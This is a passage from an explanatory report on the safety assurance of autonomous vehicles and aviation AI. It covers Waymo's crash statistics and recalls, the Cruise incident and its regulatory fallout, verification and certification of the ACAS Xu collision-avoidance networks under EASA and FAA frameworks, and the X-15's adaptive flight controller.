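The counts in the table follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo published. The intervals reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not error in the human figures, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, only a very large error in the human benchmark could account for an 82% reduction.

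Deaths are still too rare to support a similar claim. At the national rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would bring about three deaths. The 275-million-mile figure also applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's includes one. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the national death rate also includes such crashes. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

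A large improvement would be easier to prove than a modest one. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, driving about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they are safer. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it could reach 580 million miles in about a year and a half, but reaching 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

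#### Objections to the comparison

Waymo compiles these figures itself, although the research has been peer-reviewed and the company must report crashes to federal authorities. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Comparing the cars with people who drive in the same areas partly answers this objection, but we can't infer from the results how the cars would perform on snowy country roads, for example.

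The average human driver may also be too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars with few safety features, so a sober driver in a new car would probably have fewer serious crashes. Waymo could answer that the average is the right comparison if its taxis replace average trips. That seems fair for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis reduce injuries overall, but less fair for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful professional driver.

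The 271 million miles also span many versions of the software, so they are good evidence about Waymo's record as a company but weaker evidence about next month's release. And the comparison counts only crashes, so if a car drives through a construction site and happens to miss everyone, its crash rate does not change.

### From past miles to the next ones

The mileage problem becomes easier if a company only has to justify its next period of operation, as in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's 2022 model from the first section. Salako and Muhammad call this approach "confidence bootstrapping".

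Assessors begin with a probability *p* that the system has no fault capable of causing a given kind of mishap. If it does have one, mishaps occur at an unknown rate *q* per mile. After *t* miles without a mishap, the probability of *s* more is:

[*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*q*(*t* + *s*))] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*qt*)]

The denominator is the chance of the clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance of that record continuing for another *s* miles. Since nobody knows *q*, the assessors use whichever value gives the lowest answer. This worst case lies between a very high rate, which would almost certainly have led to a mishap already, and a very low one, which would be unlikely to lead to one soon.

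This formula gives the first section's result that assessors who start out 92% confident can be 95% confident of no mishaps in five times as much further operation. After 1 million miles without a mishap, they can be 95% confident about the next 5 million, for which the worst value of *q* is about one mishap in 2.7 million miles. If the fleet also completes those miles without a mishap, its record of 6 million miles supports another 30 million.

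The result depends heavily on the starting belief and on how much confidence the company wants. If it wanted to be 99% confident instead of 95%, it could justify fewer than 400,000 further miles after the first million. Assessors who started out 50% confident would be only 83% confident in the next million.

A company can use this to decide how fast to grow. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover a million miles in 100 days. If the company then expands the fleet to 1,000 cars, they will drive the next 5 million miles in 50 days, after which the assessors must review the record again.

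The model is difficult to apply to Waymo. The company has already had crashes, so assessors would need to choose a narrower mishap, such as a death caused by its software. New software and new cities also violate the model's assumptions, and the initial 92% is hard to justify for a car that relies on machine learning. Expanding in proportion to experience still seems sound, even without a trustworthy value for *p*.

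### The Cruise crash and the missing information

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly concluded that something had hit the car from the side. The car then tried to pull over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

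Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because a stopped car can block traffic, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. In ISO 21448's terms, her position there was a triggering condition that exposed an inadequate design.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later said the staff showed only the video up to the first stop and did not disclose the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff tried to play the full video to regulators but had internet problems, and that they did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

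The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits on 24 October, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise could still test with a driver. Two days later, it stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a crash like this one. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over its reporting. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

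In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that the old software could have caused a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver by then. Even at the higher rate, 50,000 miles of testing would have had only a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem. A company cannot expect to find such a fault by driving test miles, so its engineers have to think of the situation in advance or recognise it quickly when it happens.

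Regulators can respond to such a fault only if they hear about it. Boeing's certification documents for the 737 MAX omitted the larger MCAS limit, and Cruise's early reports omitted the dragging. Both omissions made the system look safer to the regulator than it was. Cruise's permission to operate was revocable, however, so the DMV could suspend its permits within weeks of learning the facts.

### Problems that Waymo found in service

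Waymo has avoided a suspension like Cruise's, but it has issued a series of recalls. The company owns the cars, so a recall usually means updating their software and filing a report with NHTSA. NHTSA (2025) and NHTSA (2026) recorded the two May recalls below, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the November total.

| Filed | Problem | Driving systems affected |
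|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Could slow down and then enter standing water | 3,791 |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes; did not stay stopped for police hand signals (two recalls) | 4,488 |

#### School buses

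The school-bus problem arose from the combination of two features, neither of which was dangerous by itself. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing.

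Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the software had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations by then, but there had been no collisions.

The problem continued after the correction. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, Texas, from January 2026 and has not yet determined their cause. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had been adequate, and said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported finishing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo may have fixed one cause and left others. Without a test that covers many kinds of school-bus encounter, a fix that works for the known cases can be mistaken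 for a fix for the whole hazard.

#### Freeway construction

Waymo's freeway service had similar trouble. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made operational changes. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

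Citing a later recall filing, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November. Wilkins writes that three more cars entered a closed section a few days later, which would mean that the new update had failed as well. But the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incident with three cars to 5 November, before the update.

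The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. Its cars still drive on ordinary streets in California, and they can return to the state's freeways once Waymo shows that its corrections work. This response is more precise than the suspension of Cruise because it withdraws permission only for the part of the service where the evidence has become doubtful. Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

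The seven cars that made the same mistake on one day also illustrate that failures within a fleet are not independent, as with two engines serviced by the same mechanic. A confused human driver usually affects one car, but every Waymo with the same software may misread the same cones. A large fleet therefore exposes rare problems quickly, but it can also repeat them many times before anyone intervenes.

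#### Children and emergency crews

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That is a good defence of the car's reactions, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with, because it was drop-off time and there were other children and a crossing guard nearby.

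Emergency crews complain that driverless cars get in their way. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies to stop their cars interfering with first responders, who do not bring extra staff to move a driverless car. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency also planned to test how driverless cars behave. In September, the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) asked for federal guidance on the same problem in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). Its members' crews had been unable to move the cars quickly from emergency scenes.

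California's new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. These rules address harm that Waymo's crash comparison would miss. If a stationary taxi delays an ambulance, the person harmed may be several streets away, and no one will record a crash.

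## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance: approving a model that no longer learns

Waymo keeps releasing new driving software, so its safety record covers many versions. Aviation regulators have started with the simpler case of a model whose training ends before it enters service and that does not change afterward. Even a fixed neural network is hard to certify, because nobody wrote the rules it follows. Researchers often study the problem using 45 small networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

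Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It often raises unnecessary alarms. Engineers designed the ACAS X family to succeed it. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu is for drones and can also advise turns. An early version of ACAS Xu flew on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014. Standards bodies published performance standards for ACAS Xa in 2018 and ACAS Xu in 2020.

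### Advice computed before the flight

ACAS Xu uses seven numbers to describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. About once a second, it chooses between "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

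Engineers work out the best choice for each situation long before any flight. They model the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present one, the chosen action and chance. They give a collision a very high cost and each alert a small one. Then they calculate backwards from the moment of closest approach:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

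Here Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*. It is the immediate cost *c* plus the average cost of the situations *s*′ that might follow, weighted by their probabilities *P*. The "min" means the system will choose the lowest-cost action from then on.

The method limits needless alarms by penalizing alerts as well as collisions. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert (invented figures). If flying straight carries a 1% risk of collision and turning cuts it to 0.1%, the average penalty is 100 points for flying straight and 20 for turning (10 for the alert and 10 for the remaining risk), so the system advises a turn. If the risks are 0.05% and 0.01%, the average penalties are 5 and 11, so the system issues no alert.

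The results go into a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes it as a table of scores, from which the system chooses the action with the highest score. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by dropping points where the scores vary smoothly, which left 120 million situations with five scores each. Those 600 million numbers still need more than 2 GB, but older certified avionics would need a version smaller than about 120 MB. Modern computers could easily hold the table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

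### Replacing the table with 45 networks

A neural network can approximate the table with far fewer numbers. It multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds the results and passes the sums through simple functions, layer by layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the table's scores.

The researchers trained a separate network for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories, which makes 45. Only one of them has to run for a given combination, so the advice takes less time to compute. As *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes, each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs. Counting one weight for each connection and one extra number for each unit gives:

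(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305 numbers

The 45 networks together contain about 600,000 numbers, a thousandth of the table's 600 million. At four bytes each, they take up 2.4 MB.

The compression loses some information, and small errors matter when two actions have nearly equal scores. If a left turn scores 50.1 in the table and a right turn scores 50.0, an error of 0.2 can reverse the advice. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that could change which action ranked first. This raised the share of situations in which the network's turning advice matched the table's from 72–74% to 90–94%.

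In millions of simulated encounters, the compressed system did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one operational measure. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out the jumps between neighbouring points in the table. Disagreement with the table is therefore not always dangerous, but it is still a problem for certification, because the table is the requirement, and the network could do well on average while giving terrible advice in a few situations.

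### What mathematical proof found

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a system, and can rule out bad advice across a whole range of inputs. It is difficult for neural networks because of their hidden units. Each hidden unit in the ACAS Xu networks passes on a positive number unchanged (the unit is "on") but replaces a negative one with zero (the unit is "off"). Once we know which units are on, the network is a set of linear equations. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

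In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues, including Julian and Kochenderfer, published a program called Reluplex that avoids examining most of these combinations. It leaves each unit's state undecided until it has to split the problem into separate cases. Engineers state a property, such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises clear of conflict", and Reluplex searches for an input that breaks it. If the program shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including the values between the table's points.

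Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. It proved several, found violations of others and ran out of time on some checks. One violated property required that, if two aircraft were far apart vertically and the system had just advised a weak left turn, the network either repeat that advice or give the all-clear. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and random testing could easily have missed it.

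Such a proof covers only the properties that engineers thought to write down. It also becomes much harder to produce as networks grow, with the work increasing exponentially in the worst case. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) made the checks much faster by compressing the ACAS Xu networks again, to two hidden layers of ten units, and calculating how far each smaller network's outputs can differ from the original's.

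A more basic limitation is that these properties describe single pieces of advice, while avoiding a collision takes a long series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined whole encounters and found collisions even when it assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flies straight. In one encounter, the network first advises a weak left turn when the aircraft are about 35,000 feet apart, but about a hundred steps later they are 471 feet apart. A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. The networks were based on an early prototype, so the finding does not show that the standardised ACAS Xu is unsafe.

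### A safety net for the network's mistakes

Another approach is to store the correct answers for the inputs the network gets wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such a system at the German Aerospace Center. They ran their networks on every point in the original table and saved each point where a network's advice differed from the table's. In flight, the system would round the current situation to the nearest point in the table. If that point was among the saved exceptions, the system would use the table's answer, and otherwise it would use the network's.

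They tested the method on two simplified, open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The table below gives the results, with the numbers of points and exceptions calculated from the figures they report.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
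| Exceptions stored | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in current avionics and can return a result in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a desktop computer. With the exceptions included, they match the table at every point. The developers did not need to hold back any data for testing, because the network was meant to memorise a known table and there were no unseen cases.

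However, real aircraft fly between the points. At 6,100 feet of separation, for example, the system has to use the answer for 5,000 or 7,000 feet. Mathieu Damour and colleagues published an earlier safety net in 2021 with proofs that covered the space between points, but only for one time value and one pair of speeds. Even that required checking 304,000 separate regions.

The simplifications are also large. The turning system assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 220 km/h), but the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,100 km/h). Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full-scale turning table would have about 1.2 billion points, more than 20,000 times as many as in their version. They present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for a certified product.

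A rough calculation also casts doubt on the memory savings. The networks in this study learn only which advisory is best and discard the scores. A plain table storing the best advisory for each point, at one byte per point, would take up about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the safety nets in both cases. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the much larger ACAS X table, which needs 4 GiB, and this makes the saving look greater than it is. However, they expect a better storage format to shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

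Discarding the scores has another drawback. When sensor readings are uncertain, ACAS Xu averages the scores across several possible positions of the other aircraft, weighted by likelihood. It can also combine scores when several aircraft are nearby. A system that keeps only the winning advisory cannot do either in the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that engineers can check a small network exhaustively, but weaker evidence that the network is worth using.

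### Why engineers cannot trace a trained network

The aviation software standard DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to code, which engineers cannot do for a trained network. In an ACAS Xu network, a turn away from approaching traffic depends on 13,305 numbers in combination, and none of them corresponds to the requirement to turn.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes how neural networks break the traceability from aircraft requirements to the finished item. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies the weights only as far as the definition of the network, and they cannot show that the weights themselves meet the higher-level requirements. The FAA also expects failure modes and effects analysis to be difficult, because engineers may be unable to identify how a network could fail.

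Coverage tests are also much less useful, because a single input runs the code for every unit in an ACAS Xu network but tests only one of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units.

Engineers can compare the ACAS Xu network with a complete specification, a table that gives the right answer for 120 million situations. Most learned systems have no such table, so regulators need another kind of evidence for them. A network that finds runways in camera images, for example, has none because nobody can list every possible image of a runway in rain, glare or snow.

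### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance", which the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished system must meet its requirements, perform well on data it was not trained on and work reliably in difficult conditions.

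Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA turns the V into a W by adding steps for data and training in the middle:

1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operational design domain.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They choose a type of network and a training method, then train the model.
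4. They test the trained model against its requirements.
5. They convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test the converted version, first alone and then as part of the whole system.

The model needs a second round of testing because the conversion can change its behaviour. For example, engineers might round the weights to save memory, and a small rounding error could reverse a close decision between turning left and turning right.

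#### Data and operating conditions

The data must be correct, complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. EASA therefore wants the test data to cover the whole operational design domain.

Covering every combination of operating conditions becomes harder as the number of conditions grows. If engineers divide each of ten conditions into ten ranges, they get 10 billion combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA requires complete coverage but there is no standard way to demonstrate it. The paper proposes removing combinations that are impossible or clearly harmless, such as two aircraft that are far apart vertically with only seconds until they pass. For a simplified vertical collision-avoidance system, this cut the number of combinations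 by about 60%.

Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if it contains at least one test. They acknowledge that even full coverage does not prove that the system behaves correctly throughout each combination. A system that passes one test at 500 feet of separation could still fail at 520 feet.

#### Generalisation and robustness

Generalisation means performing well on new data. EASA asks developers for a numerical bound on how much worse a model might do on such data, but accepts that the usual theoretical bounds are often too loose for large networks.

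A textbook bound gives an idea of the problem, even for a small network. Suppose that one ACAS Xu network fits *n* random examples perfectly. Its 13,305 numbers, at 32 bits each, can encode 2⁴²⁵·⁷⁶⁰ different networks (the exponent is 425,760). One of those networks might fit the examples by luck, so the bound has to allow for all of them. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new examples is then below:

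(425,760 × ln 2 + ln 20) ÷ *n* ≈ 295,000 ÷ *n*

Each of the 45 networks covers about 2.7 million points of the table. Even if those points were random examples, the bound would only show that the error rate was below 11%, which is useless for a safety-critical system.

With fresh test data, the zero-failure formula can give a much better bound on the failure rate, but only if the test examples resemble real flights. This is hard to ensure for the rare emergencies that matter most.

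Robustness means coping with adverse conditions, such as a dirty camera or an unusual combination of inputs. EASA also asks for evidence of stability, meaning that small changes in the input do not cause unreasonable changes in the output. A collision-avoidance system has to switch its advice from left to right at some point, so a small change in the input will sometimes reverse the advice. Engineers have to show that the switch happens in a sensible place and that the advice does not alternate between left and right as the aircraft get closer.

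EASA recognises that developers may not be able to explain a network fully. If they cannot, they have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as by limiting what the system may do.

### How much authority the AI has

The concept paper divides AI applications into three levels by who makes decisions and carries them out. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not official classifications.

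| Level | Division of work | Collision-avoidance example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The AI informs or advises a person, who decides and acts | A pilot sees "turn left" and decides whether to follow it |
| 2: human-AI teaming | The AI can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time | The aircraft starts the turn, and the pilot can cancel it |
| 3: advanced automation | The AI has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or nobody involved (3B) | A drone turns by itself |

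EASA notes that most companies plan to introduce AI in this order, which resembles the move from supervised to driverless taxis. Its more recent documents add a Level 0 for AI that analyses information in the background, with no direct contact with users and no link to decisions.

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, because bad advice at Level 1 can still cause a crash if a pilot follows it. EASA therefore also restricts machine learning by assurance level. At first, it will not accept supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, in aircraft components at level A or B. Unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no known answers, may go no higher than level D. EASA says it will revisit these limits as it gains experience.

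The limits would probably rule out a collision-avoidance network whose mistakes could directly cause a crash. This strictness seems justified for ACAS Xu, although engineers can compare the network with the table at every point. The 2022 study found collisions even with perfect sensors, and the safety nets that match the table have covered only simplified systems.

### Proposals and binding rules

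Most of this framework is not yet law. EASA describes its concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. But it has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements that a regulator writes for a design that the existing rules did not anticipate.

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in phases. Future aviation rules must take account of its requirements for high-risk AI. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wants them to support the aviation areas named in the Act first, and possibly others later. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency planned a second notice for 2026.

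EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3 and two more techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. According to a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal also allows "shadow operations" that collect real-world data. It would let developers lower a system's assurance level by one grade if they demonstrated an overall safety benefit, except for the most catastrophic failures.

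That reduction would be controversial. Supporters can argue that delaying a system that prevents more accidents than it causes will lead to more deaths. But developers would have to estimate the benefit before the system had much service experience, and the Boeing 787 battery showed how wrong such an estimate can be.

#### The industry standard

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation to fill the gap in DO-178C. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning, with models that stay fixed in service, and only up to level C. Developers cannot use the standard if a hazard assessment calls for a higher level.

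The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

#### The American approach

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which continues to change. The FAA can assess a learned system before it flies and then monitor it in service. Developers may train a new version on flight data, but they have to provide safety evidence for each version before releasing it. Nobody can assess every version of a learning system in advance, so the evidence has to cover the learning process itself or rely on safeguards around the system. The FAA treats this as a research problem and says it may require new regulations.

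The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for learned systems, because they state what a system must achieve, not how engineers must build it. But it wants new methods for showing compliance. For now, it agrees on these methods with each company in project-specific "issue papers", and it wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first. This is more flexible than Europe's approach of writing detailed specifications for AI, but it gives companies less certainty about what the FAA will accept.

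Two FAA research reports from 2026 explore possible methods. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June, reviews ways to test and verify AI. It also covers run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over from a complex controller when necessary. The report concludes that using AI safely in critical systems will require significant advances in safety methods and certification.

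*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) tested an alternative to tracing every requirement, in which developers would argue that a system has three properties. "Intent" means that the system's specification reflects what people need, "correctness" means that the system meets the specification, and "innocuity" means that anything extra it does is harmless. The paper applied the idea to an imaginary level A system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after landing. The report does not represent FAA policy, and a safety argument is much easier to complete for an imaginary aircraft than for a real one.

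| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, applied in phases | Binding |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance, but EASA can impose parts of it on a project |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | None yet |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | None |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | None yet |
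| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | None, as it is a plan |
| FAA research reports | Published in June and July 2026 | None |

#### What has reached the aircraft

The ACAS X standards cover systems that use tables, and the compressed ACAS Xu networks remain research prototypes. Researchers have shown that some other networks, including one that recognises runway signs, can fit conventional development methods up to level C, but neither a research demonstration nor an unfinished certification project is an approval.

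In a paper for a September 2026 aviation conference, EASA (2026) wrote that the industry was already exploring AI that assists aircrew, but named no approved product. Companies can seek approval for less critical uses through special conditions or issue papers. EASA's current limits and the draft industry standard offer no route to approval for a network whose error alone could cause a catastrophe.

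## Aircraft controllers that adapt in flight: X-15, F-15 and X-62A

The ACAS Xu networks stop learning before they fly. A controller that keeps adjusting itself in the air is what the FAA calls a learning system, which is harder to approve. Engineers have wanted such controllers since the 1950s because the effect of a given tail movement varies greatly with speed, altitude and damage. An adaptive controller can find suitable settings without anyone working them out beforehand.

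### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at 45,000 feet. It could climb above 350,000 feet (107 km), where the air is too thin for tail surfaces to work, so small rockets turned it instead. The tail surfaces quickly became effective again during re-entry. One of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller that Honeywell built to handle these changes.

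The X-15's MH-96 controller adjusted its gain, which is how strongly it responded to an error. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the method. When the pilot moved the stick, the controller calculated how fast an ideal aircraft would rotate and compared that with the actual rate. It multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the ideal closely, but if it is too high, each correction overshoots and requires another in the opposite direction. The MH-96 raised its gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

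The MH-96 worked well for most of 65 flights, one of which reached 354,200 feet. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, though they noticed little difference at lower altitudes. In a simulator, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable after engineers changed its aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly it unaided.

But the gain was often wrong. Slack in the control linkages could hide the trembling, which left the gain too high during re-entry. Electrical noise or a sharp movement of the stick could look like trembling and drive the gain too low. Pilots usually didn't notice, but on two flights, large commands saturated the electronics and masked the trembling, and the gain rose past the point of instability. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so while they were moving at full speed to correct the pitch, the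 pilot briefly had no control over roll.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

The same fault returned on the MH-96's last flight, after a series of other problems. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Malfunction lights came on, and the aircraft slowly turned away from its flight path.

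The pilot, Major Michael Adams, took direct control of the small rockets, but he probably misread a display that had two modes. Ground controllers had seen signs of trouble but kept telling him he looked good. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began swinging the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, killing Adams.

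The original investigation pointed to the pilot's workload and vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments. They think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. They attribute the break-up to the oscillating tail surfaces, which would probably have behaved normally if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. This was a poor safeguard because it relied on an overloaded pilot to remember a switch, much as Boeing relied on pilots to react quickly to MCAS.

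Control theorists have focused on the controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96 and modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun. With a modern adaptive controller, it recovered from the same fault. The paper concludes that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

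The simulation is decent evidence that the MH-96 could not handle a sudden loss of control power, but much weaker evidence that better mathematics would have saved Adams. The 80% figure was an assumption, and the simulation had no misleading display or ground controllers. It also failed to reproduce the recovery from the spin.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few such vehicles have flown, so this record offers little reassurance that adaptive control is safe.

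### What a stability proof assumes

After the X-15, theorists looked for ways to prove in advance that an adaptive controller would stay stable. A small example can illustrate how such a proof works. Let *x* be the error in an aircraft's pitch rate, which grows at an unknown rate *a* if nothing corrects it. The controller applies a gain *k* and raises it for as long as there is an error:

d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*x* and d*k*/d*t* = γ*x*²

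Here γ sets the speed of learning. Now choose any fixed number *K* larger than *a*, and define:

*V* = *x*² + (*k* − *K*)²/γ

Differentiating gives d*V*/d*t* = −2(*K* − *a*)*x*², so *V* falls whenever there is an error. Since *V* is a sum of squares, neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit, and the error dies away even though the controller never determines the value of *a*. Engineers call *V* a Lyapunov function.

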